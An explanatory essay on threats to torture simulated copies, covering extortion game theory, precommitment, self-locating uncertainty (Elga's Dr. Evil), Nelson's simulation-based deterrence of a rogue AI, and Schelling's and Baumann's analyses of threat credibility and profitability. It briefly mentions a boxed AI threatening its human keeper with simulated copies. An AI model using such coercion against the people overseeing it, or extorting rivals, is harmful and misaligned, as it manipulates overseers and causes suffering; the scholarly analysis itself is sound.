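# Threats of simulated suffering between rival agents, and whether precommitment or norms of noninterference can prevent them

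## What is a threat of simulated suffering?

In a threat of simulated suffering, one agent (the threatener) tells another (the target) that it will run minds on a computer and torture them unless the target hands over something of value. The minds would be copies of the target or of others it cares about. A copy is a computation that reproduces a particular mind closely enough to think as that mind would and, if simulations can be conscious, to feel as it would. No one can make such a copy of a human being today, and philosophers disagree about whether it would feel anything. The threat is still an active problem in decision theory and game theory, which study how an agent should choose when the result depends on what others choose and expect. It also concerns people who study s-risks, or suffering risks, which are futures that contain suffering on an enormous scale. *Factors of extortion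 scenarios*, an essay on how threats work and what might make them less attractive, classes such threats as an "agential" s-risk, in which an agent causes suffering on purpose.

In one short science-fiction story, aliens torture simulated people and threaten to continue until humanity builds death camps and marches all its citizens into them. The aliens are black spheres two inches across, so flimsy that they crumble when squeezed, and they have almost no weapons. Some years earlier, a few people had scanned their own brains and posted the results on the internet. Somebody then sent the files over an unencrypted wireless link, and the aliens picked them up with radio telescopes. They are now torturing a trillion copies of these people inside the spheres. General Thud's assistant, Fred, urges him to surrender. Earth has ten billion inhabitants, so there are a hundred tortured copies for every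 living person, and Fred thinks the torture is much worse than death. He concludes that surrender would produce more total utility (the decision theorist's measure of how good an outcome is). Thud rejects his advice and fires him.

Fred ends up as a short-order cook with nightmares about the spheres, and an analyst offers him a procedure to change his preferences so that the spheres stop troubling him. Most readers probably side with Thud, though the story leaves out what matters most for judging him, which is whether the aliens would have sent the ultimatum if they had expected a general who goes back to bed.

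The same predicament is easier to analyze with money in place of torture. In the opening example of *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and would cost her $500 to press. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. This is a threat, meaning an announcement that one agent will harm another unless the other complies. Bob would rather lose $1,000 than $10,000. But Alice would lose $500 and gain nothing by pressing the button, so Bob may well wonder whether she would do it.

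A credible threat is one that the target has good reason to believe the threatener will carry out after a refusal. Alice could make hers credible by wiring the button to a timer that only Bob's payment will stop. This would be a precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to a response so that one cannot, or will not, choose otherwise later. Bob can precommit too. If he announces publicly that he never pays, paying would damage his reputation as well as losing him the $1,000, so Alice has more reason to believe him. A threatener can also show resolve by carrying out part of the threat immediately, as the aliens do by starting the torture before Fred wakes the general. Neither method does much to make a threat credible if the threatener could inflict the harm only long after the quarrel is over.

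To be credible, a threat must also convince the target that complying will avert the harm. Otherwise it is as weak as a threat that nobody expects to be carried out. Fred never explains why the aliens would switch off the spheres once everyone on Earth was dead. If they would keep the spheres running regardless, the death camps would achieve nothing.

### Extortion and trade

Writers on the subject often say "blackmail" where nobody has a secret to reveal. *Blackmail / Extortion*, a glossary entry on LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted many of these arguments, reserves "blackmail" for threats to publicize information about someone and uses "extortion" for the general case of threatening someone to get something. This is close to ordinary usage, but it does not separate extortion from hard bargaining, since a shopkeeper who won't hand over a loaf until the customer pays is also withholding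 something to get something.

Extortion can leave a person with the same choice as a trade. Suppose a man plays loud music because he loves it. When he learns that it carries through the wall, he offers to turn it down for ten dollars. This is a trade, because he would go on playing even if nobody could pay him to stop. Now suppose he has no taste for the music and plays it only so that his neighbour will pay him ten dollars to stop. This is extortion, because he would switch the stereo off if he couldn't be paid. In both cases, the neighbour can either put up with the noise or pay ten dollars for silence.

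Extortion is a demand backed by a harm that the threatener would have no reason to cause if the target could not respond. Trade is an exchange that leaves both sides better off than if they had never dealt with each other. Telling them apart requires a baseline for what would have happened without the demand. *Factors of extortion scenarios* calls this the "default option" and tentatively suggests that it might be whatever each agent would have done if it simply pursued its own utility. The hesitation is fair, because a table of payoffs for complying and refusing does not contain the baseline and so cannot show whether an offer is extortion or trade.

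A rough test for telling extortion from trade is whether a person gains from being known to refuse. If the whole street knows that a woman never pays for silence, the extortionist has no reason to start making noise. The music lover will play anyway, and her reputation loses her the chance to buy a quiet evening, so with the music lover she would gain from being known to deal.

As a definition, the reputation test is too broad. Suppose a woman does all the housework in a flat she shares with a man, because dirt starts to bother her slightly sooner, and one day she says she will stop unless he does half. He would have been better off if he had sworn long ago never to do housework, so her ultimatum counts as extortion under the test, which hardly anyone would accept. A police negotiator's warning to a kidnapper that he will die if his hostage dies also counts as extortion, because the kidnapper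 too would benefit from a known commitment to ignore such warnings. Both threats seem excusable because the people making them are defending something they are entitled to, and a payoff table does not record entitlements either.

For cases like the negotiator's, *Factors of extortion scenarios* uses the term "retaliation", meaning a harm that one agent inflicts only if another has first acted harmfully or uncooperatively. The essay gives a practical reason why people judge retaliation differently from extortion. Most agents are worse off in a world with extortion, while retaliation can sustain cooperation and may leave most of them better off. The essay also notes that a law punishing people who fail to help in an emergency is technically extortion if the baseline is a pure egoist, who would walk past by default. The average person still has reason to want such a law.

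Sometimes nobody can say what the baseline is. A photographer who follows a couple to catch them in an affair, then sells them the pictures, is extorting them. If the couple strayed into the background of a picture he was about to publish anyway, he is giving something up for a fee. It is unclear which description fits a photographer who happens to prefer working in places where affairs are common.

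Simulated torture is usually a clearer case than any of these, because the threatener creates the victims in order to make the demand. Thud asks whether the copied people know anything the aliens could use, and they don't. If the aliens had been torturing them for information, and would have done so whether or not anyone on Earth was watching, then an offer to stop in exchange for something would have been a trade by the definition above. The offer would still have been repulsive, but the definition depends on incentives rather than on whether the behavior is moral.

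An agent can also use another's concern for distant minds to win concessions without threatening harm. Suppose that aliens are about to trade niobium for Earth's cobalt, and then disclose that they keep billions of cloned human workers, whom they treat well. They offer to treat the workers even better, by giving them ice cream, if Earth sends the cobalt for nothing. This is not extortion, because the aliens do not propose to make anyone worse off than before. But it relies on the same sympathy that Fred feels for the people in the spheres, and an agent that gives great weight to faraway minds will give up a lot in response to such offers.

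### How the threat differs from taking hostages

The closest familiar parallel is kidnapping for ransom. In one case in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, terrorists have captured an American journalist and will kill her unless the US government pays $1 million. The terrorists' incentives look much like the aliens', since both have a lot to gain from payment and little to lose by carrying out the threat.

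The terrorists, however, had to find and capture a journalist, and they have to feed and hide her. Each additional hostage would require another abduction. A threatener who works with copies needs no captive, only a description of a mind detailed enough to run. The people whom the aliens copied are presumably still on Earth. From one such description, the threatener can make as many victims as the computing power it is willing to use allows. That limit could matter, since nobody knows how much computation a conscious copy would take. Growing human bodies from stolen DNA would also avoid the abductions, but the threatener would have to house and feed those bodies, whereas a trillion simulated people can fit in the aliens' 2,376 small objects.

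Rescue and ransom also work differently when the victims are simulated. Soldiers can free a journalist held by terrorists, or a ransom may bring her home, and then the terrorists no longer have her. A threatener that deletes its copies after payment can keep the file and start again next year. Force does not help much against the aliens either. They break at a touch, but in their ultimatum they promise to replace each one that humans destroy with two new ones hidden in the outer Solar System.

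The kidnapper's threat is easier to verify. He can show that he holds the journalist, and the government already knows that she is missing. Nobody goes missing when a threatener makes a copy, and a video of a simulated person in pain looks the same whether or not anyone feels the pain. The aliens solve this problem by handing over engineering diagrams of themselves, which Fred's side has checked. A real threatener would need equally convincing evidence, and a target that cannot inspect the machine has reason to suspect a bluff.

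This kind of threat can target any preference that strangers can thwart with few resources. If an agent hated the existence of heaps containing a non-prime number of pebbles, a threatener could extort it by piling up such heaps on a distant planet and sending photographs. Computation makes the wish that no one be tortured easy to thwart too, because a threatener can simulate the victims.

### An example in numbers

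The later arguments reuse this example, whose figures are invented. A threatener demands 10 units of some resource from a target. If the target refuses, the threatener can torture ten copies, losing 0.1 for each, or 1 in all. The target counts each tortured copy as a loss of 5, or 50 in all. The moves follow the order that *Factors of extortion scenarios* uses for a single encounter. First the threatener decides whether to make the threat. The target then concedes or refuses, and if it refuses, the threatener carries out the threat or drops it.

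| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target concedes | +10 | −10 |
| Threat, refusal, and torture | −1 | −50 |
| Threat, refusal, and no torture | 0 | 0 |

All the numbers are relative to the baseline, the world in which the threatener never made its demand. A concession leaves the threatener 10 better off and the target 10 worse off than in that world, and it produces nothing. Compared with the torture outcome, however, the same concession leaves the target 40 better off and the threatener 11 better off, so it looks like a bargain that both should welcome. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds that, in this sense, the payoffs of extortion are equivalent to those of bargaining over gains from trade.

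The harm in this example is 50 times what it costs to inflict, compared with 20 times for Alice's button. The threatener can also enlarge the threat at will by simulating more copies. With a hundred copies, the target stands to lose 500 and the torture costs 10, which is as much as the threatener is demanding. Alice can't do this, because Bob has only $10,000 to destroy.

For simplicity, the table omits any loss from making the threat and any damage to the threatener's reputation from dropping it after a refusal. The two parties meet once, with no onlookers who might learn from the result. The payoffs alone do not determine whether the threatener would accept a loss of 1 to carry out the torture after a refusal, or what the target should do about the threat.

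The table has no column for the copies either. If they can feel, they suffer most in the third outcome, but their pain affects the game only through the 5 units that the target loses for each copy. The threatener's hoped-for gain depends entirely on that number, because a target that set it at zero would have nothing to fear from the threat.

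## Why would harm to a copy move the agent it was copied from?

In the numerical example, the target loses 5 units for each copy that the threatener tortures. The target could count this as a loss because it cares about any mind that suffers, or because it regards a copy's experiences as its own. It may also fear for itself because it does not know whether it is the original or one of the copies, a condition called self-locating uncertainty. A target can have all three reasons at once, but they rest on different assumptions, so an argument that removes one may leave the others in place.

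Moral concern is the explanation that requires the fewest philosophical assumptions. The target only has to believe that the copy can suffer and care whether it does. It need not think that the copy has any special connection to itself, so the threatener could just as well simulate strangers. Fred, for example, was worried about a trillion copies of other people. The threat would not move an agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, the field's stock example of a mind indifferent to anyone's welfare.

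The more copies there are, the less the target has to care about each one for the threat to work. The target loses 10 by conceding, so ten copies give it a reason to concede only if each counts for more than 1. If it gives distant digital minds a tenth of the weight in the example, or 0.5 each, it would lose 5 from the torture and 10 from conceding, and would prefer not to concede. The threatener could reverse that preference by running more than twenty copies.

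### Is the copy the same person?

Self-concern depends on what makes someone the same person over time. According to psychological-continuity theories, a person survives as long as an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character traits links the earlier mind to the later one. Most versions also require that the earlier mind cause the later one. If a threatener scans the target tonight and runs the scan tomorrow, the copy will remember tonight and carry on with the same plans, just as the target will.

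The original and the copy will both be continuous with tonight's target. They can't both be identical to the target, because they would then be identical to each other, yet one can be in agony while the other is eating breakfast. Many continuity theorists therefore add that the chain of continuity must not branch, or that the person is the branch with the better claim, usually the one with the original body. With either addition, the copy is not the target, and strict self-concern does not extend to it.

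The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what people should care about in survival is a psychological relation to later people, not identity. One person can have this relation to several later people. Suppose surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a separate body, and two people wake up with his memories. He can't be identical to both. But if either half alone would have preserved him, it is hard to see how the success of both operations could be as bad as death. A target that accepts this argument would regard the torture of ten copies as something like ten bad futures of its own.

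A target that accepts Parfit's view, and so stops believing in a deep fact of identity, may become less attached to its own future instead of more attached to its copies' futures. Parfit wrote that this change in belief had left him less concerned about the rest of his life and more concerned about other people. A target that reacted as he did would still have a reason to give in to the threat, but that reason would be moral concern rather than self-concern.

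Other philosophers hold that a person is a particular living body or brain. A program is neither, so on their view a copy is a new individual that mistakenly believes it lived through the original's childhood. A purely selfish target that holds this view has no reason to give in to the threat for the copy's sake.

The timing of the scan matters even on the theories that favour self-concern. The people in Fred's story had scanned their brains years before the aliens ran the files. The copies continue from the originals as they were on the day of the scan, so nothing the originals experience after that day leads into the spheres. A threat to scan someone tonight gives a believer in continuity more to fear, because the copy would inherit the state of mind in which the target is now deciding.

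### Not knowing which one is the original

Self-locating uncertainty, here an agent's uncertainty about whether it is the original or a copy, can move a target that cares about nobody else, including its copies. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Elga imagines Dr. Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never lies, writes to tell him that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate has experiences indistinguishable from his and is reading the same letter. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

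Dr. Evil might have resolved beforehand to ignore duplicates, since he doesn't care what happens to them. Elga argues that this doesn't help him once he has read the letter, because the duplicate remembers making the same resolution. Dr. Evil can trust that somebody lived the life he remembers, but not that it was him. Elga's rule is that predicaments within the same world that feel exactly alike deserve equal credence, or degree of belief. With N indistinguishable copies, the chance of being the original is therefore 1/(N+1).

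Elga derives the rule from a thought experiment. Researchers put a man, Al, to sleep, toss a coin with a 10 percent chance of heads, and duplicate him whichever way it lands. Al and the duplicate wake up feeling exactly the same. Each should assign heads a probability of 10 percent. If one of them learned that he was Al, he should still assign it 10 percent, because the duplication happens either way. This makes "tails, and I am Al" nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al".

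Now suppose he learns instead that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga argues that the probability of heads should again stay at 10 percent, so "tails, and I am the duplicate" is also nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, at 45 percent each. The two heads possibilities get 5 percent each, so the man has an even chance of being Al.

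To defend the contested step, Elga changes the story so that only Al or his duplicate wakes. The researchers put the duplicate into a coma if the coin lands heads, and Al if it lands tails. Whoever wakes remembers being Al. If he trusted that memory, he would conclude that the coin had landed heads, whichever way it had actually landed. Elga infers that waking up gives the person who wakes no information about the coin.

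An agent could threaten an entirely selfish rival by running ten copies of it in replicas of its surroundings, sending the same demand to the original and the copies, and promising to torture any copy that refuses. If the rival is the original, it loses 10 units of utility by conceding. If it is a copy, it loses nothing by conceding, because it has no real resources to hand over, but it loses 5 units in pain by refusing. Its chance of being the original is 1/11, or about 9 percent.

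| Copies | Chance of being the original | Expected loss from conceding | Expected loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 33% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 25% | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1 | 5.0 |

With three or more copies, the selfish target does better to concede. A target that cared about each copy as much as the example assumes would also concede at three, since three copies at 5 each outweigh a payment of 10. The two targets make the same choice for any number of copies, N, because both compare 5N with 10. Fear for oneself can therefore lead to the same concessions as compassion. The best-known version of the threat is a LessWrong puzzle in which an AI confined to a sealed computer threatens its human keeper this way.

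### Objections to the self-locating argument

Elga's coma case may assume what it is meant to prove. A man who woke up certain that he was Al would learn a lot about the coin, since Al wakes only after heads. Waking is uninformative only for someone who already thinks himself as likely to be the duplicate as to be Al. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects more broadly that indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty and tend to give incoherent results in paradoxical cases. A gambler with a fair die faces risk because he knows the odds, but Dr. Evil may have no basis for assigning any odds, including even ones.

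These objections weaken the rule more than the threat. In the example, a selfish target should concede whenever its credence in being a copy is above two-thirds. With ten copies, the rule puts that credence at 91 percent, so it could be quite inaccurate without changing the decision. If the disutility of torture were 90 instead of 5, any credence above one in ten would be enough to make conceding the better choice. Doubts about the exact odds do not give Dr. Evil the reason he needs to stay nearly certain that he is the original, so they do not make him safe.

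A different objection is that a copy may be unable to help itself. The Force judges the duplicate by what the duplicate does, but in the example as first set out, the threatener tortures all ten copies if the original refuses, so a copy's own answer changes nothing. A selfish agent that considers only what its choice causes would refuse, because conceding is useless if it is a copy and loses it 10 if it is the original. An agent that also considers what its choice indicates might still concede, since the original thinks exactly as it does and will presumably answer the same way. The threatener can avoid the problem by judging each copy by its own answer, but then it has to simulate the target's surroundings and the whole exchange of messages as well as the pain.

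The argument also has little force against a target whose goals are outside the simulation. A general who cares only about holding a real city can choose as if he were the original, because if he is a copy, his choice will not affect the city.

Elga accepts that Dr. Evil should surrender, but is uncomfortable with this conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, each in a state matching his own and set to be tortured if it surrendered. He would then think he was probably one of them. The Force could respond with thousands of brains and Dr. Evil with millions, in what Elga calls a "brain race". A target with a hundred copies of its own, facing the threatener's ten, would give itself a 100 in 111 chance of being one of its own copies. The side with more computing power would win, whatever the merits of its demand. The target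 could also reward its copies for refusing instead of torturing them for conceding.

### Nelson's deterrence proposal

In 2007, Rolf Nelson suggested using the same kind of doubt on an agent with no concern for suffering, on a blog whose posts include *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). Suppose a rogue AI that people have no power over wants to calculate some number to 400 decimal places and would turn the whole Earth into computer hardware to do it. People promise in advance that if they build a friendly AI instead, they will have it run a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same observations. They will let the copy finish its calculation if it spares the people in its simulated world, and shut it off otherwise. A real rogue AI that reads about this promise cannot be sure that it isn't the copy.

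The proposal threatens the copy only with the loss of its calculation, not with torture. Nelson assigns the AI a payoff of 1 for taking over without regard for anyone, 0.999 for taking over but leaving people reasonable autonomy, and 0 for being shut off. Sparing people is then the better choice if the AI thinks the chance that it is in the simulation is greater than 0.001. The threshold is this low because sparing people reduces the AI's payoff so little.

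Elga's rule can't supply that doubt, because it covers only minds that exist in the same world, and Nelson's copy exists only in a history in which people built the friendly AI. Elga rejects as absurd the stronger claim that all indistinguishable predicaments deserve equal credence, since everyone would then have to take seriously the idea of being a brain in a vat. The rogue AI must therefore judge how likely each history is. Nelson makes this easier by having a coin toss decide whether a competent programmer or a careless one builds the AI. His AI also gives more credence to explanations of its observations that take shorter programs to write, and each extra bit halves the credence. The simulation hypothesis could be about ten bits longer than its rival, and so about a thousand times less likely by this measure, and still deter the AI.

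The proposal works only on an AI that can get what it wants inside a simulation. An AI that wants to finish a calculation can do so equally well there, but one that wants real paperclips has no use for simulated ones and would act as though its world were real. Nelson lists this among the ways the plan could fail. The AI might also destroy the world before it considered the question, or its builders might have programmed it to assume that its world is real. It could also create many simulated copies of itself, a defence much like Dr. Evil's brains in vats, or modify itself to ignore such threats.

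Nelson thought that success was unlikely, but likely enough to make the attempt worthwhile. He admitted that neither he nor his readers would accept such reasoning in their own case, and he guessed that Elga, if pressed, would not surrender either. *Message to Any Future AI* nevertheless includes the idea, as "Rolf Nelson's attack", in a longer argument that an AI is probably inside a simulation that tests its benevolence. The proposal shows that indifference to suffering only partly protects an agent from its rivals, because if a simulation can fulfil the agent's goal, whoever runs the simulation can threaten to withhold that fulfilment.

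### Can simulated minds suffer?

Nelson's copy only has to compute what the original would compute. A threat that relies on moral concern works only if the copy feels something, since a target that cares about suffering has no reason to protect a program that cannot suffer. The argument from self-locating uncertainty usually depends on a feeling copy too. If simulations are never conscious, a target that is certain of its own experiences can be certain that it is not a copy.

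Philosophers who expect simulations to be conscious generally think that a mind depends on the pattern of processing, not the material that carries it out. On this view, a sufficiently faithful simulation of a brain would have the same experiences as the brain. Philosophers who disagree think that consciousness depends on something in living tissue that a program would describe but not reproduce.

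In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) estimates a roughly 60 percent chance that large-scale simulations with conscious minds will become feasible if nothing halts technological progress over the next century. By "large-scale" he means at least tens of thousands of simulated minds. He thinks crude simulations of that size are already feasible, but he is unsure whether any existing computer technology is of the right kind to produce consciousness. He is more optimistic about systems that closely reproduce the workings of a brain. The estimate is one philosopher's judgement, but anyone who accepts it should think ten conscious copies at least as likely to be feasible, since ten are no harder to run than tens of thousands.

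Saad lists threats among the ways simulations could cause suffering on a catastrophic scale, along with careless research, games and the use of simulated workers. A manipulative agent might run such simulations to make its threats credible. It might also move an uncooperative digital mind into an unpleasant simulation, in which case the victim is the target itself, not a copy. Saad adds that digital minds might be capable of suffering much worse than any biological creature can undergo, and that a malevolent agent could hide large simulations in a small physical space. Both possibilities would let a threatener cause more harm with the same resources.

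A target that wants to avoid mistreating systems that merit moral consideration may give in to a threat against minds that it only suspects of being conscious. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, name such mistreatment as one of two dangers that a morally acceptable course of AI development should avoid, along with creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity.

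Doubt about whether copies are conscious affects compassionate and selfish targets differently. Suppose the target gives a 60 percent chance to its ten copies being conscious. (This is Saad's figure for a different question, used here for convenience.) A compassionate target expects to lose 30 from the torture, which is still three times what it would lose by conceding, and the threatener can make up for further doubt by adding copies. A selfish target cares whether it is itself a copy, which is possible only if the copies are conscious. Its credence in that is ten-elevenths of 60 percent, or about 55 percent, which is below the two-thirds at which it should concede. Even a million copies could not raise the figure above 60 percent.

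That ceiling depends on how the target reasons from its own existence. Some principles of self-locating belief favour hypotheses with more observers. If the target weights each hypothesis by its number of conscious minds, the hypothesis that there are eleven minds counts for eleven times as much as it otherwise would. The target's credence in being a copy then rises to about 86 percent, and it should concede after all. Philosophers disagree about which principle is right, so a threatener could not be sure how a selfish target would respond even if it knew what the target thought about consciousness.

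### Are ordinary threats cheaper?

*ASI Already Knows About Torture*, a post defending open discussion of s-risks ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence), argues that conventional threats take fewer resources and work better than threats to simulate mass suffering. Most people would not be moved by the suffering of simulated beings. A president who heard that a vast number of them were about to suffer would think the caller was crazy and ignore the threat. Even if a philosopher took it seriously, the threatener could target the philosopher's family, career or body instead.

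This is hard to dispute as a point about people today, but it is weaker when both parties are advanced agents and the target cares about digital minds as much as biological ones. Such a target would not dismiss the call. It might have no body to injure and no relatives to kidnap, and the threatener might have to break through its defences to damage its property. The threatener can torture copies on its own hardware without going near the target. A conventional attack on a well-defended rival would be unlikely to do as much harm for the same money.

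An agent that wants no one to be tortured is more exposed to this kind of threat than agents with some other goals. If a rival makes a thousand paperclips and melts them down, a paperclip maximizer is no worse off than before. To hurt it, the rival has to destroy paperclips that already exist or prevent ones that would otherwise have been made. When a compassionate agent meets one that is indifferent to suffering, only the compassionate agent can be threatened this way.

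Ordinary threats would still be better in some disputes between advanced agents. If the threatener controls the target's electricity supply, it can threaten to cut the power, and the target can check that the switch exists. A threat of simulated torture is more useful against a target that the threatener can't otherwise reach. Conventional threats were unavailable in both Elga's and Nelson's scenarios, because Elga put Dr. Evil in an impregnable battlestation and Nelson assumed that people would have no power over the rogue AI.

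## When does such a threat succeed without being carried out?

In the numerical example, the threatener does best if the target hands over 10 units and no torture takes place. Whether it can expect this depends on what it would do after a refusal, so game theorists solve such examples from the last move backwards, a method called backward induction. After a refusal, the threatener would lose 1 unit by torturing the ten copies and nothing by dropping the matter, so it would drop the matter. The target can predict this, and it refuses because it would lose 10 units by conceding and nothing by refusing. The threatener can predict the refusal, so it has nothing to gain by making the threat.

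Such a threat can succeed without being carried out if the threatener binds itself before making the demand. Suppose it gives control of its computers to a program that nobody can stop and that will start the torture unless 10 units arrive by noon. The target then loses 10 units if it complies and 50 if it refuses. Unless it has already bound itself to refuse, it gives the threatener the 10 units, and no copy suffers.

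In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) distinguished such threats from plain statements of intent. A firm that says it will cut its prices if a competitor does may only be describing what it would want to do anyway. With the other kind of threat, the threatener has no incentive to carry it out, either before the target decides or afterwards. It may still have an incentive to commit itself to doing so, since "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end". The more certain the torture is to follow a refusal, the less likely the target is to refuse, and so the less likely the torture is to happen.

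In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture published in 1968, Daniel Ellsberg analyzed the same problem with a table of payoffs. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the answer or punish it. Punishing usually hurts the threatener too, which makes the threat implausible from the start. Ellsberg listed four ways to overcome this. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it will lose if it backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. He added that some threateners really are irrational, and gave Hitler as an example.

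### Making the threat believable

A forfeit can make a threat credible, though it is less secure than it looks. Schelling imagines a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller must now accept $16,000 or lose the sale. A threatener could similarly deposit 2 units with an outsider, who keeps them if the threatener fails to torture the copies after a refusal. Torture would then leave the threatener 1 unit worse off and backing down would leave it 2 units worse off, so it would carry out the threat.

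Schelling points out that this commitment is weak because someone can pay the third party to cancel the bet. In the torture example, the threatener itself would want to do so after a refusal. The outsider gets nothing if the torture goes ahead, so it should accept half a unit to cancel the arrangement, and the threatener would rather pay that than lose 1. A target that foresees this will refuse. The deposit works only if nobody can reach the outsider in time, or if the outsider's business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. Schelling thought institutions of that kind might develop.

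Once a threat has failed, both sides benefit from undoing the commitment, so any loophole the target can see makes the threat less credible. Schelling concludes that a threatener should leave as little as possible to judgement and tie the punishment to a visible act. A demand for "cooperation" lets the two sides agree later that the target has complied, whereas a demand for 10 units in a particular account by noon doesn't.

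But a trigger that no one can override can also go off by mistake. If the transfer fails, or the demand never reaches the target, the program starts the torture at noon even though the threatener would want to call it off. The threatener could prevent such accidents by keeping a way to stop the program, but a target that knew the program could be stopped would have reason to refuse.

Another of Schelling's methods is to divide one large threat into a series of small ones. The threatener could torture one copy a day until the target pays. It loses only 0.1 each day, and it has an obvious reason to torture the first few copies as a lesson to the target. Schelling makes a similar point about landlords, who find it easier to remove tenants by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to evict them by force. If the target pays after three days, the threatener still gains 9.7, but three copies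 have suffered and the target has lost a total of 25. The threat also weakens as fewer copies remain. When only two of the ten are left, the target would lose as much by paying as by letting the threatener finish, so it has no reason to pay unless the threatener makes more copies.

A threatener can also make a threat credible by seeming irrational, which requires no outsider and no program. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) remarks that a man at the door who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 has a better chance if his eyes are bloodshot. He adds that a threat's credibility may depend on how much the threatener would lose by carrying it out. Simulation helps the threatener here because the torture lowers its payoff by only 1, so the target only has to suspect that revenge is worth more than 1 to it. If the torture lowered its payoff by 100, the threatener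 would have to seem far more vengeful.

### How sure does the target have to be?

In InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), the columnist Tim Harford describes a bank robbery in December 1958. An old woman put a glass of colourless liquid on the counter and passed the teller a note in which she claimed it was acid and threatened to throw it unless she got the money. Throwing it would have gained her nothing and lengthened her prison sentence, but the teller filled the bag. When she was caught at a second robbery, her glass held tap water. Harford notes that the money wasn't the teller's own. He also thinks that small doubts about a robber's rationality can be enough to make a threat work, and robbing a bank with a glass of liquid is already unusual behaviour.

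How likely the threat must seem before the target should concede depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the target's estimate of the probability that the threatener will carry out the torture after a refusal. The target expects to lose 50*p* by refusing and is certain to lose 10 by conceding, so it should concede if *p* is greater than 10/50, or 20 percent. In general, the threshold is the demand divided by the harm. It was close to zero for the teller, who lost almost nothing by handing over the bank's money.

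Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, applied the same kind of reasoning to nuclear war. He defined "critical risk" as the probability of an American attack above which Soviet leaders would rather strike first than wait. Ellsberg wanted American planners to keep this threshold high, so that an ambiguous warning would not be enough to make a Soviet first strike look rational. A target of extortion has a similar reason to want a high threshold. If its threshold is 20 percent, it should give in even if it thinks the threatener is three times as likely to be bluffing as to be serious.

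### When most threats fail

The threatener also takes a risk, because it seldom knows how a target will respond. Let *q* be the probability that the target concedes, *d* the value of the demand to the threatener, and *c* what the threatener loses by carrying out the torture. A threatener that always carries out its threat after a refusal expects to gain *qd* − (1 − *q*)*c*. This is positive if *q* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *d*), which in the example is 1/11, or about 9 percent. Alice, who would lose $500 by pressing her button and demands $1,000, needs the chance of concession to be more than one in three. Anything that raises *c*, such as a counterthreat, lowers the expected gain from making the threat.

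Suppose that 30 percent of targets concede. The threatener then expects to gain 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3 units per threat. Over a hundred threats, it collects 300 units from the 30 targets that concede and spends 70 torturing 700 copies when the other 70 refuse, which leaves it with 230. The targets lose 300 units in payments and 3,500 through the torture.

When simulation takes few resources, threats can therefore be profitable even if most of them end in torture. A kidnapper who failed seven times out of ten would probably run out of money or get caught, but this threatener gains enough from one success to make up for ten failures. If it can't tell in advance which targets will probably refuse, it has no profit motive to avoid them.

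The threatener can also save money by using fewer copies. If the target is certain that the torture will follow a refusal, three copies are enough. Torturing them costs 0.3, so the threats are profitable if more than about 3 percent of targets concede. But a target that doubts the threat will be carried out may refuse if it involves only three copies.

| Copies | Cost of the torture | Harm to the target | Target concedes if its *p* is above | Threats pay if the share conceding is above |
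|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 15 | 67% | 3% |
| 10 | 1 | 50 | 20% | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 500 | 2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.2% | 91% |

Schelling argued that a threat meant to deter can be too large only if its size makes it hard to believe, because a threat that succeeds is never carried out. That is true when success is certain. When some threats fail, the threatener has to carry them out, and larger threats take more resources to carry out.

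### Baumann's three ratios

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Tobias Baumann uses three ratios to judge whether extortion is likely to work. He illustrates them with an example in which Alice threatens to destroy Bob's $10,000.

| Ratio | Extortion works well if it is | Alice and Bob | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r*₁: the threatener's gain from a concession, divided by its loss from carrying out the threat | above 1 | 2 | 10 |
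| *r*₂: the target's loss from conceding, divided by how much more it would lose if the threatener carried out the threat | below 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| *t*: the harm to the target, divided by the cost to the threatener | above 1 | 20 | 50 |

Baumann thinks that all three ratios have to favour the threatener. If the button destroyed $5,000 of Alice's own money, *r*₁ would fall to 0.2 and her threat would be much less plausible. If she demanded $9,000, *r*₂ would rise to 9, and Bob would have little reason to pay, since he would lose almost as much by paying as by refusing. During the Cold War, a nuclear power could have done its rival enormous harm, but it could not sensibly have demanded money not to attack, because the rival could have struck back, which made *r*₁ very low.

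The first two ratios correspond to the thresholds above. If *r*₁ is above 1, threats can benefit the threatener even when fewer than half the targets concede. If *r*₂ is below 1, the target should concede even if it thinks the threatener is somewhat more likely to be bluffing than not.

The condition on *t* is redundant when the demand is worth as much to one side as to the other, as it is in both examples. Then *t* = *r*₁ × (1 + 1/*r*₂), which is always above 2 if the other two conditions hold. Baumann illustrates a bad *t* with a button that would destroy all of Alice's money along with Bob's, but *r*₁ for that button is only 0.1, so the threat already fails the first condition. The ratio *t* is more useful as a measure of how little the threatener must give up to cause harm, because it stays the same however many copies the threatener runs.

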